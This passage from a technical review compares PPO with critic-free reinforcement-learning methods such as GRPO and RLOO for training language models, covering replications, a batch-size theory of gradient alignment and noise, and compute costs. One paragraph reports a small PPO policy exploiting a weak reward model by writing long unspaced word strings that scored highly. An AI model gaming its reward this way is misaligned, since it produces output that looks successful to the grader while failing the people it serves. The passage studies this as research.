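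Implementation details may have shortened PPO's answers. Huang and colleagues found that dividing PPO's rewards by their standard deviation, an optional step in the original OpenAI code, made summaries shorter. They also found that a reward model's outputs can be very low before a response is finished. For a summary with a final score of 0.65, the outputs at the first six tokens were between about −4.5 and −7. A critic that starts as a copy of such a model has the same bias toward low early values, which Yuan and colleagues blamed for PPO's collapse on long reasoning. This bias can't be enough on its own to make PPO fail, because Huang and colleagues initialized their critic this way and still got good summaries.

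Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use human judges for the final comparison or study over-optimization of the reward model. The second omission matters because they evaluated the checkpoint with the highest test reward, and a method that optimizes faster may also exploit the reward model sooner.

### Replications with learned rewards

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes with PPO to reproduce OpenAI's summarization results. They used four random seeds per size, λ = 0.95, four passes over each batch and a million episodes. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. In the 2024 comparison, PPO's win rate was 67.6% with the same base model and task. The 12-point gap is not a precise measure, because the judges were different and the higher figure is a best result. Huang and colleagues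 also trained for longer, since the earlier runs used no more than about 307,000 prompts. Still, their result shows that PPO with a bootstrapped critic can work well on short summaries.

PPO was less dependable at 1 billion parameters. In two runs the KL divergence from the supervised model reached about 50 and 85, and the policy wrote long strings of words without spaces. The reward model gave this text high scores, while GPT-3.5 preferred it less than 20% of the time. The main cause seems to be the reward model, which agreed with GPT-3.5 in only about 40% of comparisons, a weakness that RLOO could also have exploited.

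Hugging Face's RLOO experiments started from Huang's supervised and reward models, so they are the closest to a controlled replication. With two responses per prompt, the 6.9-billion-parameter model won 78.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, slightly more than the original RLOO had won with four. Hugging Face describes this result only as competitive with PPO. RLOO's 10-point lead seems to have largely disappeared against a more carefully implemented PPO.

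The published RLOO score from these runs is probably a low estimate of what the method could do. The trainer used PPO's clipped loss with one ratio for the whole response, and rounding errors between generation and training build up over a response. In one ten-token example, rounding alone produced a ratio of 12.2 instead of the correct value of 1. Clipping removed the gradient from about 3% of PPO's data and 20% to 40% of RLOO's.

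Spangher and colleagues ran the largest comparison on preferences, with more than 3,500 training runs. They tested at least sixteen algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same summarization and dialogue datasets as the 2024 paper. Both tasks used a learned reward model, and for summaries they also tried a rule-based reward that combined overlap with a reference text and a length penalty. REINFORCE with a baseline, GRPO, DPO and two other methods ranked near the top under both kinds of reward, but PPO did not.

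This supports the case for simple methods but is weaker evidence about critics, because a plain actor-critic method, which also learns a value function, had reward curves similar to those of the leading group. The search covered three settings per algorithm, and for PPO these did not include λ. The win rates are also imprecise. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, was right about 70% of the time and was used on 200 prompts per method. If its mistakes were random, a true difference of 10 points would show up as only 4, and each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

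### Comparisons with checked answers

*DeepSeek-R1*, a paper by GRPO's developers, includes a short comparison with PPO in an appendix. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion active for each token, on MATH problems. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source programs, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ at 1, it came close to GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that PPO can match GRPO but needs tuning and extra memory for a critic. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), contains the same experiment.

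Ahmadian and colleagues found the same sensitivity to λ in a sweep that used a learned reward and much shorter responses. But λ = 1 is not always best. Yuan and colleagues, using a pretrained critic, got much better results at 0.99. A policy can gain more from bootstrapping when the critic is more accurate, so a comparison at a single λ mostly tests how well that λ suits the critic.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two further arguments against PPO. First, a long chain of thought may revise or contradict its earlier parts, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a prefix. This is a real difficulty, although the critic only has to predict an average over possible continuations. Second, PPO's KL penalty accumulates over tokens and may discourage long responses. This is an objection to including the penalty in the reward, which RLOO also does, rather than to using a critic.

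In multi-turn tasks, the ranking of methods varies by task. In *CAPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions by searching (HotpotQA and 2Wiki), carry out household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) and shop on a simulated website (WebShop).

| Method | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | WebShop, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 38.0 | 50.1 | 69.4 | 34.6 |
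| GRPO | 36.8 | 48.3 | 75.4 | 36.2 |
| RLOO | 37.4 | 47.3 | 73.9 | 35.0 |

PPO was slightly ahead on the questions and clearly behind in ALFWorld. The paper's method, which has the critic evaluate complete actions instead of tokens, did better than all three. A critic can therefore be useful even in tasks where standard PPO performs worse than a group baseline.

### Alignment and noise

Most of these experiments used one batch size. Wei and colleagues argue that this hides the main pattern, because a larger batch reduces the variance of a gradient estimate but not its bias. GRPO should therefore gain more from larger batches than methods with a bootstrapped critic, since its main weakness is variance and theirs is bias.

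Their theory measures how closely an estimate points along the true policy gradient, g. It ignores the estimate's length because optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel it. Two numbers describe the estimate ĝ from a single response:

c = cos( E[ĝ], g ) and ν = Var(ĝ) / ‖E[ĝ]‖²

The alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient, and equals 1 if the average points exactly the right way. The noise scale, ν, is the variance relative to the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of B responses,

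E[ cos(ĝ_B, g) ] ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

The batch gradient is the sum of its average and noise. The average has length ‖E[ĝ]‖, and its component along g is c‖E[ĝ]‖. The noise adds nothing to this component on average, but it raises the batch gradient's expected squared length to ‖E[ĝ]‖²(1 + ν/B). Dividing the component by the square root of this expected squared length gives the formula. The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of averages.

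Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. A critic with heavy bootstrapping might give c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and one with light bootstrapping c = 0.95 and ν = 300. The expected cosines are then:

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 256 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
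| 16,384 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

No batch size can lift a method above its own c. Setting the two formulas equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

B* = ( c_PPO² ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² ν_PPO ) / ( c_GRPO² − c_PPO² )

In the example, B* is 1,500 with heavy bootstrapping and about 6,200 with light bootstrapping. If the critic serves only as a baseline, PPO's alignment is also 1, so the two methods approach the same limit and neither has a lasting advantage from direction. Including each response's own reward in the group mean leaves GRPO's c at 1, while dividing by the standard deviation can lower it slightly.

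### How task length enters

Wei and colleagues also derive a limit on how fast noise can grow with the number of tokens or actions, H. Take plain REINFORCE with a final reward between 0 and 1, and let C be an upper limit on the expected squared length of ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t) for any token. Then

Var(ĝ) ≤ C · H and ν ≤ C · H / ‖g‖² − 1

The proof uses the fact that, given the prefix, the next token's ∇ log π_θ averages zero, which is also why baselines don't bias the gradient estimate. Its products with the gradients of earlier tokens therefore average zero too, so the expected squared length of the sum over tokens equals the sum of the H expected squared lengths, which is at most C · H. Multiplying the sum by a reward between 0 and 1 can't make it longer, so the variance is also at most C · H. For scores between −M and M, such as those from a clipped reward model, the limit is C · M² · H.

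Doubling a response's length doubles the upper limit on the noise, so keeping ν/B below the same level may take a batch twice as large. The actual noise may be lower. The limit assumes that the true gradient does not shrink as tasks get longer, and it doesn't cover group baselines or bootstrapped advantages. Wei and colleagues use the limit as a reason to vary length and batch size together, but say it can't be used to predict where the results of PPO and GRPO will cross.

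### What 1,200 training runs found

The experiments consisted of more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective, which applied IcePop's mask to extreme ratios and had no KL penalty. They differed in how they computed advantages. PPO drew one response per prompt and GRPO drew up to 16, but both used the same total number of responses per update.

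This version of PPO differs greatly from the 2017 algorithm. It has no clipping, and its critic is trained in much the same way as in Best Practice Critic Optimization, with pretraining for the language models, observed-reward targets, privileged information and a length-adaptive λ. A smaller α in the rule for λ means more bootstrapping, so the observed reward counts for less. At the first token of a long response, its weight is about 0.00005 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5.

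The mathematics runs trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 10,000 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens and three seeds. The terminal runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to complete tasks by typing commands, in up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, with one seed. All rewards came from checking either the final answer or the computer's final state. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

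| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
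| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

With small batches, PPO outperformed GRPO on both tasks, by up to 2.7 points on mathematics and 5.9 points on the terminal task. On mathematics, GRPO outperformed the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO at batch sizes of 1,024 and above and matched the other two versions. On the terminal task, GRPO needed a batch size of 2,048 to match PPO.

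Two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a jointed figure run (HalfCheetah), allowed a cleaner test of episode length. On the pendulum task, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 at a batch size of 4 for episodes of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200 actions. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO with light bootstrapping was still ahead at 65,536, the largest batch size tested.

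These tasks were also small enough to measure the gradients directly. On HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200, and the cosine formula predicted the measured values with a typical error of 0.003. PPO was less well aligned than GRPO at every checkpoint between updates 500 and 5,000, as the theory assumes. But PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so an imperfect critic sometimes made the estimate worse in both respects. Wei and colleagues did not measure alignment or noise scale in the language-model runs.

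Bootstrapping itself seems to have contributed little to the critic's success. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of the version with α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. In mathematics, showing the critic the reference answer also made little difference to the policy's accuracy. A critic that saw the answer explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the last token, compared with 53% for one that didn't, but validation accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points. This is relevant to RLHF, where no reference answer exists. However, the team tested it only with α = 1.5, and a heavily bootstrapped policy would depend more on the critic's accuracy.

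The theory may explain the 2024 preference results. A bootstrapped critic should do worst when responses are short and batches are large. Ahmadian and colleagues used answers of a few dozen tokens, with 2,048 responses per update for Llama and 256 for Pythia, and PPO's deficit was largest on Llama. The base models also differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Accuracy for a given amount of computing

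At equal batch sizes, PPO uses more compute because it also has to train the critic. It is more useful to compare runs that reach similar accuracy. In the terminal, PPO with α = 0.5 scored 33.8 with a batch of 128 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). GRPO scored 32.9 with a batch of 512 and used an estimated 342 GPU-hours.

The 91 GPU-hours exclude about 50 for pretraining the critic, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. A single run with its own pretraining would take about 141 GPU-hours, still well under half of what GRPO used. But each terminal result comes from one training seed, and the published error bars cover only repeated evaluation of the finished model. PPO's advantage over GRPO is better supported than the exact ratio, since both versions of PPO led at both smaller batch sizes.

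With large batches, the advantage shifts to GRPO. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less computing. GRPO with a batch size of 1,024 had the highest mathematics average in the table, 48.3, and used less computing than any run with a batch size of 4,096. At these batch sizes, sampling has already removed most of the noise that a critic could remove.

PPO's lead with small batches may come partly from using more prompts per update. An update with 128 responses covered 128 different terminal tasks in PPO but only 8 in GRPO. Wei and colleagues tested other group sizes in mathematics and found that groups of 16 came within 0.02 of the best expected cosine at every batch size they measured. This suggests that 16 was a reasonable choice for large batches, but the cosine is low for small ones, so 0.02 could be a sizable share of it. They didn't test other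 group sizes on terminal tasks. All the runs also had a fixed number of steps and used the same policy learning rate at every batch size, although large batches often allow a higher one.

### What published recipes use

Most published training on checked answers uses critic-free methods. In the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), most open reproductions of DeepSeek's reasoning models used GRPO with rewards for accuracy and often for format or length. Later large-scale recipes, including GSPO for Alibaba's Qwen models, CISPO at MiniMax and IcePop for Ring-1T, changed how the probability ratio is handled but kept a baseline computed from the group of sampled responses.

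Critics have come back into partial use since 2025, in ByteDance's VAPO for mathematics and in single-response training for agents. According to Wei and colleagues, VAPO used batches of 512 and the agent method used batches of 128. PPO led at both sizes in their own terminal experiments. In mathematics, its lead was less than one point at a batch size of 256 and gone by 1,024, so we can't attribute VAPO's success to batch size with much confidence.

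Detailed public recipes for preference rewards seem to be rarer than those for rewards that a program can check. According to Lambert, early work mostly built on PPO, and REINFORCE-style methods then became more popular because they use less memory and are simpler. TRL users can still use the 2024 RLOO method through Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*. DeepSeek used GRPO for both kinds of reward. *DeepSeek-R1* lists roughly 146,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Of these, 66,000 were general prompts with preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the rest had answers that a program could check.

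The popularity of critic-free methods is weak evidence that they train better policies. Wei and colleagues give three reasons why open-source developers stopped using critics: lower memory use, simpler code and unreliable value estimates. Only the last concerns the quality of the resulting policy, and how unreliable the estimates are depends on how well the critic was trained.
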